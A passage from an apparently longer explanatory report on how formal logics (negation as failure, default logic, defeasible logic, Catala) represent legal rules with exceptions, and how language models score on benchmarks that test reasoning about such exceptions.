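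Almost all of GPT-5's matching error came from choosing the wrong lists. It scored 0.714 on matching possessions to exemptions when it had to work out whose law applied and choose the lists itself, and 0.983 when the prompt supplied the correct lists. The first score was 0.286 short of perfect. Supplying the lists removed 0.269 of that shortfall, which was therefore propagation error, and the remaining 0.017 was stage error.

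Weaker models had both problems. Supplying the lists raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.265 to 0.629, removing about half of its shortfall. Such a model would improve a great deal if it chose the law better, but it would still make many wrong matches.

The method stops working neatly when a correct answer makes the model worse. This happened mostly on the fourth task, the unprotected total:

| Model | No help | Given the lists | Given the matches | Given the values |
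|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.650 | 0.917 | 0.588 | 0.557 |
| o3 | 0.681 | 0.907 | 0.529 | 0.539 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.662 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.563 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.414 | 0.735 | 0.519 | 0.531 |

GPT-5's score fell by 0.062 when it received the correct matches. Subtracting the scores would therefore give a negative propagation error, which makes no sense as a measure of harm from earlier mistakes. Receiving the matches must have caused some new difficulty.

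Training may have accustomed reasoning models to solving problems from start to finish, which could explain this, but so could the way the prompts present the help. In one example that supplies the matches, the facts no longer include where the debtors had lived. The model has to infer which lists are available from the exemptions named in the matches, while the prompt still contains the laws of other states. If the prompts for the fourth task are similar, a model could easily calculate a total for a list that the debtor cannot use, or leave out a list that the debtor can use.

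This would also explain why the correct matches helped with the final schedule, where the model needs only the best list and not a total for each. They raised GPT-5's score on that task from 0.61 to 0.78.

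## How logic represents rules with exceptions

A program calculated the correct answers to the OpenExempt bankruptcy problems, so people first had to write the exemption rules in a form that a program could apply. Computer scientists and logicians worked on this kind of task decades before language models existed. Much of their effort went into exceptions, because the logic mathematicians use in proofs handles them badly.

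### Why a new fact causes trouble

That logic, classical logic, has a property that logicians call monotony: adding premises never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the formal definition. If Σ and Σ′ are sets of premises and φ is a conclusion, then

if Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ

where ⊢ means "is enough to prove". Mathematicians depend on this, since a new theorem never undoes an old one.

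In law, a new fact can undo a conclusion. If a museum charges visitors but admits children under six free, a cashier who knows only that Mia is a visitor concludes that she must pay, but has to withdraw that conclusion on learning that she is five. If the rules were written in classical logic as "every visitor pays" and "no child under six pays", it would still follow that Mia pays, and it would also follow that she doesn't. Any statement can be derived from a contradiction there, even one unrelated to admission.

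The rule can be repaired by writing the exception into it, as in "every visitor who is not under six pays", but anyone applying it must then rule out every exception first. *A tutorial on default reasoning* (Antoniou, 1998) illustrates the problem with a lecturer who normally takes the bus to work. There might be a strike, he might be in a hurry, or the streets might be icy. He would have to list every possible obstacle in his rule and check that none applied before leaving home, by which time he would have missed his lecture. The lower courts' approach in *Cunningham* would have put plaintiffs in the same position.

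### Negation as failure

One solution is to assume that an exception does not apply unless someone shows that it does. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) used this method to translate a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language whose rules have the form "A if B and C".

Under section 11(1), people who had a certain older form of citizenship and the right to live in the United Kingdom became British citizens when the Act took effect. Section 11(2) excludes some of them. Simplified, the program's rule is:

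- x becomes a British citizen under section 11(1)
- if x had the older citizenship just before the Act took effect
- and x had the right of abode at that time
- and not [section 11(2) prevents x from becoming one].

The "not" in the last line is negation as failure, which means that "not Q" holds when every attempt to show Q fails. Section 11(2) has its own "unless", so its rule includes a second "not". If the program can show that the "unless" applies, it can no longer show that section 11(2) prevents the person from becoming a citizen, so the person becomes one.

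This method also gives the right result for Ilse. Without proof of Kaffa's size, it cannot show that Kaffa is exempt, so Kaffa remains liable.

Negation as failure depends on the closed world assumption, which treats whatever the program cannot establish as false. Sergot and colleagues thought this reasonable where the legislation lists every case in which something holds, but they warned that finding every provision that might matter is notoriously hard in law.

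The Act's rule on abandoned babies was harder to translate. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a parent who was a British citizen or settled there, "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies. Negation as failure cannot distinguish this from proof that neither qualifies, so the program would treat "the contrary" as shown and deny the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of what the drafters intended. Sergot and colleagues worked around the problem by having the program ask its user whether the parents had failed to qualify, but only once someone had identified them both.

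Robert Kowalski, who also worked on the program, returned to the closed world assumption in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989). Under this assumption, the program treats its rules as the only ways to reach a conclusion, even if the drafters didn't mean them to be. He proposed that programmers declare when they have entered every rule for a concept, and use negation as failure only for those concepts. The method is still in use, for example in eFLINT, a language for checking software against laws and contracts (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, 2025).

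### Default logic

Raymond Reiter built the assumption that nothing unusual is going on into the logic itself. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), a technical report that became a journal article in 1980, he treated conclusions reached this way as beliefs that later observations may overturn. His rules, called defaults, have three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

If the prerequisite is known and the justification is consistent with everything else that is known, the conclusion follows. Antoniou gives a simplified version of a German rule under which the state usually expels foreigners who commit crimes, but not political refugees:

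criminal and foreigner : expel / expel

A separate, ordinary rule provides that political refugees are not expelled. As long as nothing indicates that a convicted foreigner is a refugee, expulsion is consistent with the known facts and the default applies. Once someone shows that the foreigner is a refugee, expulsion contradicts the facts and the default no longer applies.

A default can also express the rule on abandoned babies:

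found abandoned : a parent qualifies / a parent qualifies

If the parents are unknown, it is consistent to assume that one of them qualifies, so the baby is a citizen. If someone later identifies the parents and proves that neither qualified, that conclusion no longer holds. Sergot and colleagues pointed out that the Act has no provision for this case, so under the logic the child would lose citizenship without any section authorizing it.

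Defaults can conflict. Suppose one default forbids under-18s from driving at night, and another allows people travelling to work to do so. Noor, who is 17, is driving to a night shift at a bakery. Applying either default blocks the other, because their conclusions contradict each other. There are therefore two possible sets of conclusions, which Reiter called extensions, and Noor may drive in only one of them. A cautious reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, and so reaches no conclusion about whether Noor may drive. Reiter's original logic has no separate ranking of defaults to settle the conflict, but later versions added one.

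### Defeasible logic

Donald Nute developed defeasible logic, a different system, later in the 1980s. *Defeasible reasoning* (Nute, 1988) describes the kind of thinking this logic models as reasoning on the assumption that the case is normal. The system includes priorities between rules, and it came with a working program from the start.

The standard account here is *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic* (2000), by Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, who include Guido Governatori. A set of legal rules in this logic has five parts:

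- Facts are statements that nobody disputes, such as "Noor is 17".
- Strict rules, written with →, have no exceptions: anyone who is 17 is under 18.
- Defeasible rules, written with ⇒, hold unless something defeats them: a signed will is normally valid.
- Defeaters, written with ⇝, can only block a conclusion. Signs of a possible forgery do not prove that a will is invalid, but they may be enough to stop a court from concluding that it is valid.
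- The superiority relation, written with >, records which of two conflicting rules is stronger. "r₂ > r₁" means that r₂ beats r₁ when both apply.

A rule is applicable when the logic can prove all its conditions. The logic defeasibly proves a conclusion when some applicable rule supports it, and a stronger applicable rule beats every applicable rule against it. Write R[q] for the rules that support q, R[¬q] for the rules against it, and +∂q for "q is defeasibly provable". Then +∂q holds if:

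1. some rule r in R[q] is applicable, and
2. for every rule s in R[¬q], either s is inapplicable, or some applicable rule t in R[q] has t > s.

Under the full definition, if facts and strict rules alone prove q, the two conditions above are unnecessary. If facts and strict rules alone prove ¬q, meeting those conditions is not enough to prove q. Defeaters count as rules against q but never as rules for it. A rule counts as inapplicable only if the logic can show that at least one of its conditions is unprovable.

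The rule t that beats an opponent need not be the rule r that started the argument. Antoniou and colleagues illustrate this with the platypus. Two rules support the conclusion that it is a mammal, because it is a monotreme and has fur, and two support the opposite conclusion, because it lays eggs and has a bill. The monotreme rule beats the egg rule and the fur rule beats the bill rule. Both opposing rules are beaten, though not by the same rule, so the conclusion is that the platypus is a mammal.

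### Three rules about driving at night

Noor's town has three rules. Let q stand for "may drive at night":

- r₁: under 18 ⇒ ¬q
- r₂: travelling to work ⇒ q
- r₃: curfew ⇒ ¬q

The priorities are r₂ > r₁ and r₃ > r₂, so the permission for work is an exception to the age rule, and the curfew is an exception to that exception.

| Facts | Priorities | Applicable rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | Both | r₁ | May not drive |
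| Under 18, travelling to work | Both | r₁, r₂ | May drive |
| Under 18, travelling to work, curfew | Both | r₁, r₂, r₃ | May not drive |
| Under 18, travelling to work, curfew | Only r₂ > r₁ | r₁, r₂, r₃ | No conclusion |

If Noor is out with friends, r₁ supports ¬q. The only rule that supports q is r₂, which does not apply because she is not travelling to work, so she is not allowed to drive.

If she is on her way to the bakery, r₂ supports q. Rules r₁ and r₃ oppose q, but r₂ is stronger than r₁, and r₃ does not apply without a curfew. The logic therefore proves that she may drive. It cannot also prove that she may not, because no applicable rule against driving is stronger than r₂.

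During a curfew, r₃ supports ¬q and beats r₂, the only rule supporting q, so the logic now proves that she may not drive. Each new fact has reversed the previous answer, which classical logic does not allow.

Without r₃ > r₂, the logic cannot prove ¬q, because r₂ applies and nothing beats it. It cannot prove q either, because nothing beats r₃. The missing priority makes no difference on nights without a curfew, so whoever wrote the rules might not notice that it is missing until the first curfew.

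The logic also yields no conclusion about an adult driving home from a party when there is no curfew, because none of the three rules applies to him. The town needs a weaker general rule that people may drive. Antoniou describes an engineer who discovered a similar gap while programming an air conditioner. He had rules for running the machine and for stopping it for safety or to save power, but the program's feedback suggested that a rule was missing. He added one to leave the machine off unless another rule required it to run.

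"No conclusion" can therefore mean that no rule applies or that two rules conflict and neither prevails. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether police may share personal data and handles the two cases differently. If no rule applies, the system prompts the user for more facts. If applicable rules contradict each other, it records the conflict for an expert to resolve, since the most likely cause is a badly written rule or a missing exception.

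Some designers choose a default answer for cases that the rules leave open. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus suggest that an AI agent should by default treat sensitive acts, such as sharing someone's personal information, as forbidden and everyday acts, such as walking, as permitted.

### When the two logics disagree

Default logic and defeasible logic can give different answers from the same rules. One of Antoniou's examples concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not. Republicans are also normally football fans. Pacifists normally oppose the military, and football fans normally do not. The example gives no rule priority over another.

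Defeasible logic cannot prove that Nixon was a pacifist, because the first two rules conflict and neither overrides the other. The rule about pacifists therefore does not apply. Nothing then opposes the rule about football fans, so it follows that he did not oppose the military. In default logic, there is one extension in which he is a pacifist who opposed the military, so a cautious reasoner draws no conclusion.

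The same choice arises in law when a step in the argument is unresolved. If two rules conflict over whether Ilse is a consumer, defeasible logic may exclude any later argument that depends on her being one. Default logic keeps that argument as a possibility, and the doubt can carry through to the final answer.

### Where priorities come from

The priority maxims can supply the superiority relation. In Antoniou's example of specificity, one rule makes contracts with minors usually unenforceable, and another makes a minor's contract to repay an educational loan enforceable. The second rule is more specific because it has all the conditions of the first and one more, and a program could work that out by comparing them. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) gave an early formal method for preferring the more specific of two answers.

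Noor's rules show how easily a comparison by specificity fails. As written, r₂ is not more specific than r₁, because it also covers adults who drive to work. It would be more specific if the drafters had written "under-18s who are travelling to work may drive". Under either wording, specificity cannot rank the curfew against r₂, because the curfew also affects people who are not going to work, and r₂ also applies when there is no curfew.

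Comparing rules by date or rank requires information from outside the rules. If parliament passed r₂ in 2015 and a city council ordered the curfew in 2024, r₃ is the later rule but r₂ is the higher one, so someone must also decide which maxim prevails. Sometimes neither date nor rank is available. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) discusses two rules of table manners from the philosopher John Horty: do not eat with your fingers, but do so if the food is asparagus. Nobody knows who made these rules or when, so specificity is the only way to decide between them. Joyce's method lets the user choose which maxim to apply.

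Olson and colleagues instead build specificity and date into their system, which lets an AI agent follow instructions that change over time. Suppose a patient called Karli tells the agent to share her health conditions with her children, and later tells it not to share her medical records. The later, broader prohibition wins, and the agent stops telling the children. If the designer had always put specificity first, the earlier, narrower permission would have won and the agent would have kept telling them. If Karli had instead allowed the agent to share her records but forbidden it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the narrower prohibition would win whichever instruction came first. The program works out these priorities automatically, but only after someone has chosen how to rank the instructions.

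### Exceptions in tax code

The programming language Catala is designed for tax and benefit rules, which leave relatively little to judgement. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) based it on a version of default logic with priorities. Programmers work with a lawyer, copying the statute into the file and writing the code for each paragraph directly beneath it.

Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code. People who sell their main home don't have to pay income tax on the gain if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The next paragraph of the section limits the untaxed gain to $250,000, and the one after that raises the limit to $500,000 for married couples who file a joint return and meet certain conditions. A single seller with a gain of $420,000 pays tax on $170,000 of it, while a qualifying couple with the same gain pays no tax on it.

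Statutes put the general rule first and the exceptions later, while many programming languages work best with the special cases first. *CUTECat* (2024), a later paper on Catala, points to the practical cost: lawyers struggle to follow the resulting code, and programmers cannot easily tell which lines to change when the law changes. In Catala, the programmer defines the limit as $250,000 under the first paragraph, then defines it as $500,000 under the second and puts the word "exception" in front. To find the limit, the program follows these steps:

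1. It checks every exception attached to the general rule.
2. If exactly one applies, it uses the value from that exception.
3. If none applies, it uses the general rule, provided that the rule's own conditions hold.
4. If two or more apply, it stops and reports a conflict.

An exception can have exceptions of its own, which the program checks first. Catala sets priority by attaching each exception to the rule it overrides, whereas defeasible logic uses a separate list of priorities. If the programmer forgot the word "exception" in section 121, the program would still handle single sellers, but it would stop at the first qualifying couple because two definitions of the limit would apply.

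Catala's *Tutorial* shows two exceptions that conflict in an invented tax code. The general rule taxes income at a flat rate. Article 5 sets rates of 20% and 40% for people without children, and Article 6 exempts people who earn less than $10,000. Someone with no children who earns $8,000 would owe $1,600 under Article 5 and nothing under Article 6. The program stops and displays both articles.

The tutorial advises programmers to take such a conflict to a lawyer rather than resolve it themselves. In this case, the tutorial gives Article 6 priority because that article comes later and is better for the taxpayer. The programmer then marks Article 6 as an exception to Article 5, and the program returns zero.

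In Catala's 2021 design, the program would stop even if both exceptions gave the same amount. Defeasible logic lets rules that agree apply together, so r₁ and r₃ both forbid Noor to drive during a curfew, and neither has to beat the other. Catala's stricter approach exposes overlaps that the drafters may not have considered, but only when the program runs on a case that triggers both exceptions. If nobody tests a childless person on a low income, the conflict may first appear when the program cannot process a real taxpayer's return.

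## Do exceptions to exceptions defeat models?

A program that applies written rules gives the same answer however deeply the exceptions are nested. Simpson and colleagues, whose company Aethis sells a rule engine of this kind, argue that nesting makes language models fail.

*Confidently Wrong*, a July 2026 paper, describes two faults. In exemption anchoring, a model neglects a valid exemption once someone has failed the main requirement. In exception chain collapse, a model loses track of which exception defeats which. An example of exception chain collapse would be a model that said Noor could drive to the bakery during a curfew because she was travelling to work.

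### A law for spacecraft crews

To separate exceptions from everything else that makes law hard, Simpson and colleagues invented a Spacecraft Crew Certification Act. Its rule on flight readiness has four conditions:

- **A:** the applicant has at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- **B:** the applicant is 60 or older, which removes the need for A.
- **C:** the mission is orbital, which cancels the exemption for age.
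- **D:** the applicant has at least 1,000 flight hours, which removes the need for A in every case.

An applicant who is not exempt must meet A. "If not exempt, then A" means the same as "exempt or A", so the applicant passes when this formula is true:

(B and not C) or D or A

One applicant is 59 and has 1,000 flight hours but no licence. A is false because the licence is missing. B is false because the applicant is a year too young, so C makes no difference. D is true, and the applicant passes. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, and GPT-5-mini did so in two of three, while GPT-5.4 was right every time.

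Models failed this case most often, yet it hardly tests nesting. Neither the age exemption nor its cancellation applies, and a single fact, the 1,000 hours, decides the outcome. The same is true of most of the other failures that Simpson and colleagues list. One applicant is 25 and has 1,500 hours, another is 22 and has 1,001, and a third is a dolphin with 1,200 (the Act excludes only Vogons). The remaining applicant, a licensed 60-year-old with 999 hours on an orbital mission, meets the main requirement. These failures look more like exemption anchoring than a collapsed chain.

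The models may even have seen a chain where there was none. Suppose a model took D to rescue only those people whose exemption for age had been cancelled. Its formula would be:

(B and (not C or D)) or A

The 59-year-old fails under this formula because B is false. Simpson and colleagues observe that most of the models treated the veterans' exemption as if it depended on age, which is what this reading would produce. The reading is wrong, since the Act exempts veterans of any age, but a model that adopted it would have misjudged what the exemption attaches to rather than failed to follow several levels of exceptions.

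### Different scores under the same name

The spacecraft test has 68 cases. Simpson and colleagues ran it in March 2026 and repeated part of it in April:

| Model | Correct in March | Correct in April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | Not repeated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 | Not repeated |

Every error in March was a false rejection. When Simpson and colleagues ran Opus 4.6's seven failed cases ten more times each, it got all 70 wrong, so taking the majority answer over repeated runs would not have helped. By April it failed only one case, although Anthropic had announced no new version. That improvement is too large to be chance, though Sonnet's loss of two cases is small enough to be.

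Simpson and colleagues conclude that the model changed while its name stayed the same. That is the most likely explanation, but not the only one, because the April runs used a separate replication script. It reused the original prompts, but differences between scripts had misled the team before. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5.3 a score of 3 out of 11 on a set of insurance cases, instead of the correct 7, because the script cut off some answers and counted the blanks as errors.

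They also withdrew a finding about reasoning effort. The paper had reported that GPT-5.4 solved 7 of the same 11 cases at low effort. When they repeated the test with full records, the model solved all 11. They had no saved script to reproduce the first result. Nobody can repeat the GPT-5.3 test, because OpenAI retired that model's name between March and April.

### A reminder with side effects

To keep the model from overlooking exemptions, Simpson and colleagues wrote a prompt that told it to evaluate each one independently and warned it about exception chains. With this prompt, Opus 4.6's score fell from 61 to 44. Its false rejections fell from seven to four, but its false acceptances rose from zero to 20. It wrongly accepted people with 499 flight hours, people whose medical certificates had expired, and people over 60 on orbital missions, for whom the Act cancels the exemption.

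The spacecraft test could expose this overcorrection because it includes both people who qualify and people who don't. Huang and colleagues tested their reminder about retroactivity only on old-law cases, so they could not have detected it.

This is still only one prompt, tested on two models in March. It barely changed GPT-5.4's answers and led to one new error. Simpson and colleagues planned to test three other methods but had not done so by July 2026: showing the model worked examples, having it criticise its own answer, and having it evaluate each route separately before combining them.

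### A real chain, in an insurance policy

The insurance test comes closer to the problem in the paper's title. It uses an invented policy for construction projects, modelled on clauses from the London market. Suppose a badly designed beam fails, and workers have to break through a sound wall to reach it. The policy treats the costs as follows:

1. It never pays to repair the defective part, here the beam.
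2. It does pay for damage to other property that results from the failure.
3. It does not pay for damage done only to reach the defect, such as the wall.
4. On projects worth at least £100 million, it pays for that damage after all.
5. It does not do so if the defect was in the design.
6. On projects worth at least £500 million, the limit on design defects disappears.

The insurer therefore pays for the wall on a £500 million project but not on a £200 million one. In March, GPT-5.4 got 56 of 58 insurance cases right. One of its two errors was refusing a claim like this at £500 million, although it accepted the same claim at £800 million. It had evidently followed all six steps at £800 million, and at £500 million misjudged whether "at least £500 million" includes £500 million.

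In April, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each solved all 74 cases in an enlarged version of the test, and Sonnet 4.6 solved 72. Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that the test no longer separated the best models from their own engine, so they wrote 20 harder cases. GPT-5.4 solved all 20 at low reasoning effort and 19 at its default setting, where it wrote no intermediate reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 also solved 19, and Opus 4.7 solved 18.

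One case accounts for three of the four errors. In it, someone causes damage on a £200 million project in order to reach a defect, and the damage does not result from the failure. According to the answer key, the policy does not cover this damage, because the fourth step can restore cover only if the damage first qualifies under the second. The three configurations that failed this case all answered that the policy covered the damage, which is the opposite of exemption anchoring.

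In these results, newer models seem to have been losing this weakness. Opus 4.7, the newest model in the paper, made no errors in the spacecraft test or the enlarged insurance test, and two in a set of cases written to be difficult. Simpson and colleagues argue that the gap reopens whenever the cases get deeper, but twenty cases, with most of the errors on one of them, are too few to show that. Their separate argument about unannounced changes does not depend on such a gap.

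Models also did well on real law. In two tests based on British naturalisation requirements, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each got all 99 cases right. The requirements include alternative routes, such as an exemption from the test on life in the UK for people aged 65 or over, but no exceptions nested three levels deep.

### Who wrote the answers

The Aethis engine scored 225 out of 225 across the four original tests. It was bound to, because the answer key is the company's own formal version of the rules, which the engine executes. The score therefore doesn't show whether the formal version matches the law.

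The answer key is more reliable for some tests than for others. Lisa Doake, an immigration solicitor and one of the paper's three authors, wrote the British cases. Paul Simpson, who is not a lawyer, wrote the original insurance cases, and no insurance specialist has checked the answers. For the 20 harder cases, the team wrote down a reason for each answer before consulting the engine, so they are less likely to have copied its output. A specialist might still disagree with the key on the case that three configurations failed. In the spacecraft test, the team wrote 20 of the 68 cases after seeing where models went wrong, so the failure rate overstates how often such errors would occur in ordinary use.

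### The LegalBench comparison

Simpson and colleagues also tested the Aethis system on nine tasks from LegalBench, whose questions and answers other researchers had written. Here the system also had to extract the facts from each question, which it did with Claude Sonnet 4.6 before its engine applied the rules. The models used for comparison received LegalBench's standard prompts and answered without the engine.

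Simpson and colleagues picked three of the tasks because these combine several conditions, as the definition of hearsay does. They drew the other six at random. The table adds up the correct answers in each group:

| System | Three chosen tasks (99 questions) | Six random tasks (850 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Aethis system | 96 | 804 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89 | 506 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88 | 791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 | 796 |

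GPT-5.4's low score on the random tasks comes largely from the format of the prompt. The standard prompts include several worked examples, and with them GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to almost everything on some tasks. On one task about contract clauses, it answered "yes" in 304 of 308 cases. When Simpson and colleagues removed the examples, its score on the 154 questions used for the comparison rose from 83 to 143, compared with 150 for the Aethis system. GPT-5.4's total would probably be much higher with better prompts, but they tried this on only one task, so nobody knows how much higher.

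On the random tasks, the system beat the two Claude models by 8 and 13 questions out of 850, which could be chance. Its lead was larger on the chosen tasks, but the team had adjusted the system's guidance for those tasks while looking at all the test questions, an advantage the models did not have. Adding the engine also helped the stronger model less on hearsay, raising accuracy by 14 percentage points for Sonnet and 3 for Opus 4.7.

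Simpson and colleagues call the chosen tasks the closest outside equivalent to their exception chains. The resemblance is loose, because combining the elements of hearsay does not require working out which exception defeats which. The comparison is evidence that a solver can help with rules that have several parts, but it provides little evidence about nested exceptions.

### When an exception arrives late

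Academic researchers have tested exceptions with problems whose correct answers a program computes. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) tests what happens when a model is given an exception after it has reached a conclusion. The benchmark has 900 conversations about invented things, so that models cannot rely on what they know about the world.

A short conversation built from its templates might begin by stating that the Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium. The model should answer "yes" when asked whether this supports the Zibber being made of titanium, then withdraw that answer when it is told that the Zibber is an exception. Longer conversations add chains of rules, irrelevant facts, and experts of differing reliability who contradict each other. In a separate set on inheritance, kinds of things pass properties down to their subtypes. An exception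 can block a property for one subtype, and a further exception can restore it for a subtype below that one.

Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. They compared updates that support the model's current "yes" with updates that defeat it. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the models:

| Model | Default rules: supporting | Default rules: defeating | Inheritance: supporting | Inheritance: defeating |
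|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 95.8 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 91.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 93.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 89.9 | 53.5 |

Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the human tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. The comparison does not quite establish that, because the gap could also come from a tendency to repeat the earlier answer whatever the update says. After a supporting update the right answer is still "yes", so a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on those updates and zero on the others.

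Some of the errors may come from how DERELAB scores answers rather than from a failure to revise. If the Zibber is an exception to the rule about tools, it might still be made of titanium, so "unknown" is a reasonable answer, but DERELAB accepts only "no". GPT-5-mini was right after only 20% of the defeating updates, yet it kept its first answer in only 2% of the cases in which the correct answer had changed by the end, so it probably often answered "unknown". The instructions for default rules don't explain when to say "no" and when to say "unknown". The instructions for the inheritance questions do, and GPT-5-mini was almost perfect on those.

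This would also explain a result that puzzles Sadhu and colleagues. When they asked GPT-5-mini whether a defeating update strengthened or weakened the conclusion, it correctly chose "weakened" 95% of the time. They infer that the model knows the conclusion has weakened but does not act on it. However, if the model had changed its answer from "yes" to "unknown", it would have been acting on it.

Ambiguous labels cannot explain all the errors, because GPT-5.1 and several other models also missed many defeating updates on inheritance. The instructions asked for a one-word reply, so models without a reasoning mode could not work through the problem before answering. Qwen3-32B's accuracy after defeating updates on default rules rose from 31% when it answered immediately to 87% when it reasoned first. Longer chains were also harder, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on unbranched inheritance chains fell from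 93% in the easy set to 71% in the hard one.

DERELAB's scores combine the conflicts between experts with its other questions, so they do not show how well models use priorities.

### Tracing whole arguments

Priorities play a larger part in *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark that tested 18 models on 1,440 problems about sets of conflicting arguments. In half of the twelve tasks, the model has to analyse the arguments, for example by finding where the support for a claim fails. In the rest, it has to change the outcome by adding rules or priorities. A program computes or checks the answers, and its results for the status of every claim matched those of a second program written by other researchers.

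One problem asks which of six claims are justified, overruled or undecided. The claims have meaningless names, and part of the problem reads, in simplified notation:

- mk7 and not-mk7 are both premises, and not-mk7 has priority.
- mk7 ⇒ lq8, and lq8 ⇒ dv8.
- ko9 ⇒ ls2, but gn5 ⇒ not-ls2.
- ls2 ⇒ ik2.

The priority defeats mk7, so mk7 is overruled, and so is dv8, which depends on it. Neither side wins the conflict over ls2, so ls2 and ik2, which depends on it, are undecided.

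The problems use two ways of comparing arguments. Under the last-link principle, the argument with the stronger final rule wins. Under the weakest-link principle, the argument whose weakest part is stronger wins. An argument that starts from a weak premise and ends in a strong rule could therefore win under the first principle and lose under the second.

The table gives the percentage of problems that selected models solved completely, each at its best setting:

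| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 | Last link | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4 | 88.1 | 76.5 | 92.9 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 76.7 | 49.6 | 70.8 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 | 50.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3 | 58.8 | 26.2 | 50.1 | 28.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 |

These scores are strict because one wrong claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. When classifying claims, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 97 out of 100 for individual claims but got every claim right in only 62% of the problems. For someone like Ilse, who wants to know one thing, the score for individual claims is the better guide.

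On that task, models erred more often on undecided claims and on claims that needed longer derivations. The number of claims in the question did not seem to affect accuracy. This suggests that exceptions are hard partly because they add steps, which make any derivation harder, and partly because models tend to resolve conflicts that should stay unresolved, or fail to detect them.

Most models did worse under the weakest-link principle, which requires them to look back through the whole argument, than under last link. Deveci and colleagues caution that the weakest-link and last-link groups contain different problems. When they asked a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to solve 60 weakest-link problems under last link instead, its success rate rose from 17% to 27%. The reverse switch made no clear difference. Models found it even harder to add priorities that produce a given outcome. In the weakest-link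 version of this task, no configuration solved more than 27% of the 60 problems, and most solved at most two.

Newer models do better here too. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 34.5% of all the problems at its best setting, less than half of Gemini 3.8 Flash's score. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models, so their results can't be compared directly with the spacecraft scores.

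Training can also improve performance, though mostly on the same kind of problem. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on fresh problems, rewarding it for correct answers, and its success rate on unseen problems rose from 20% to 53%. The gain was 56 percentage points on tasks that change the outcome and 10 on tasks that analyse the arguments.

Little of this carried over to DEFREASING, a 2025 benchmark by Emily Allaway and Kathleen McKeown. It tests whether models know when a property of a kind passes to its members. For example, "birds fly" supports "sparrows fly" but not "penguins fly". The trained model scored 70.2%, almost the same as before training. Across twelve model configurations, those that did well on ArgGYM tended to do slightly worse on DEFREASING, although with so few the pattern may be chance. On Belief-R, another test in which new evidence should change an earlier conclusion,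 the model almost never revised its answer before or after training. A good score on one kind of exception is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another.

### Inferring the exception from cases

Sometimes the task is to find the exception. Suppose a museum's records show that most visitors paid but a few did not. The rule "Children under six enter free" might explain the records. A list of the people who did not pay would also explain them, but it would not help determine whether the next visitor has to pay.

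*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested eleven models in February 2026 on 600 abstract problems of this kind. Each problem has several small worlds of 9 to 12 objects and a general rule that some of the objects break. The model must write one definition of an exception that makes the rule consistent with every world. Declaring everything an exception would usually work, so the benchmark also counts how many objects the definition exempts.

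The most reliable models exempted about 1 to 1.5 more objects per world than the minimum a solver calculated. When Batzoglou applied the definitions to new worlds, the excess roughly doubled in two of the three versions of the test. In the version where a definition had to work however the missing facts turned out, many failed altogether. GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum on the original worlds, but its definitions were very long and often failed on new worlds, as a list of names would in the museum example.

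## Do compliance checkers notice when a rule does not apply?

A company may have to check a document against hundreds of rules, many of which do not apply. Banks and accounting firms are trying out compliance checkers for this work.

Suppose a city requires restaurants with more than 20 seats to list allergens on their menus from 1 July. In August, a café with 12 seats submits a menu without a list. A checker that matches menus to rules by topic may report a violation, although the rule does not cover the café. Checkers can go wrong at three points:

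- **Finding the rule.** The search misses the rule, or returns it without a separate section that exempts school canteens.
- **Reading its scope.** The checker has the rule but overlooks the seat limit or the start date.
- **Judging the facts.** The checker reads the limit correctly but counts 24 seats, because the floor plan shows the summer and winter layouts side by side.

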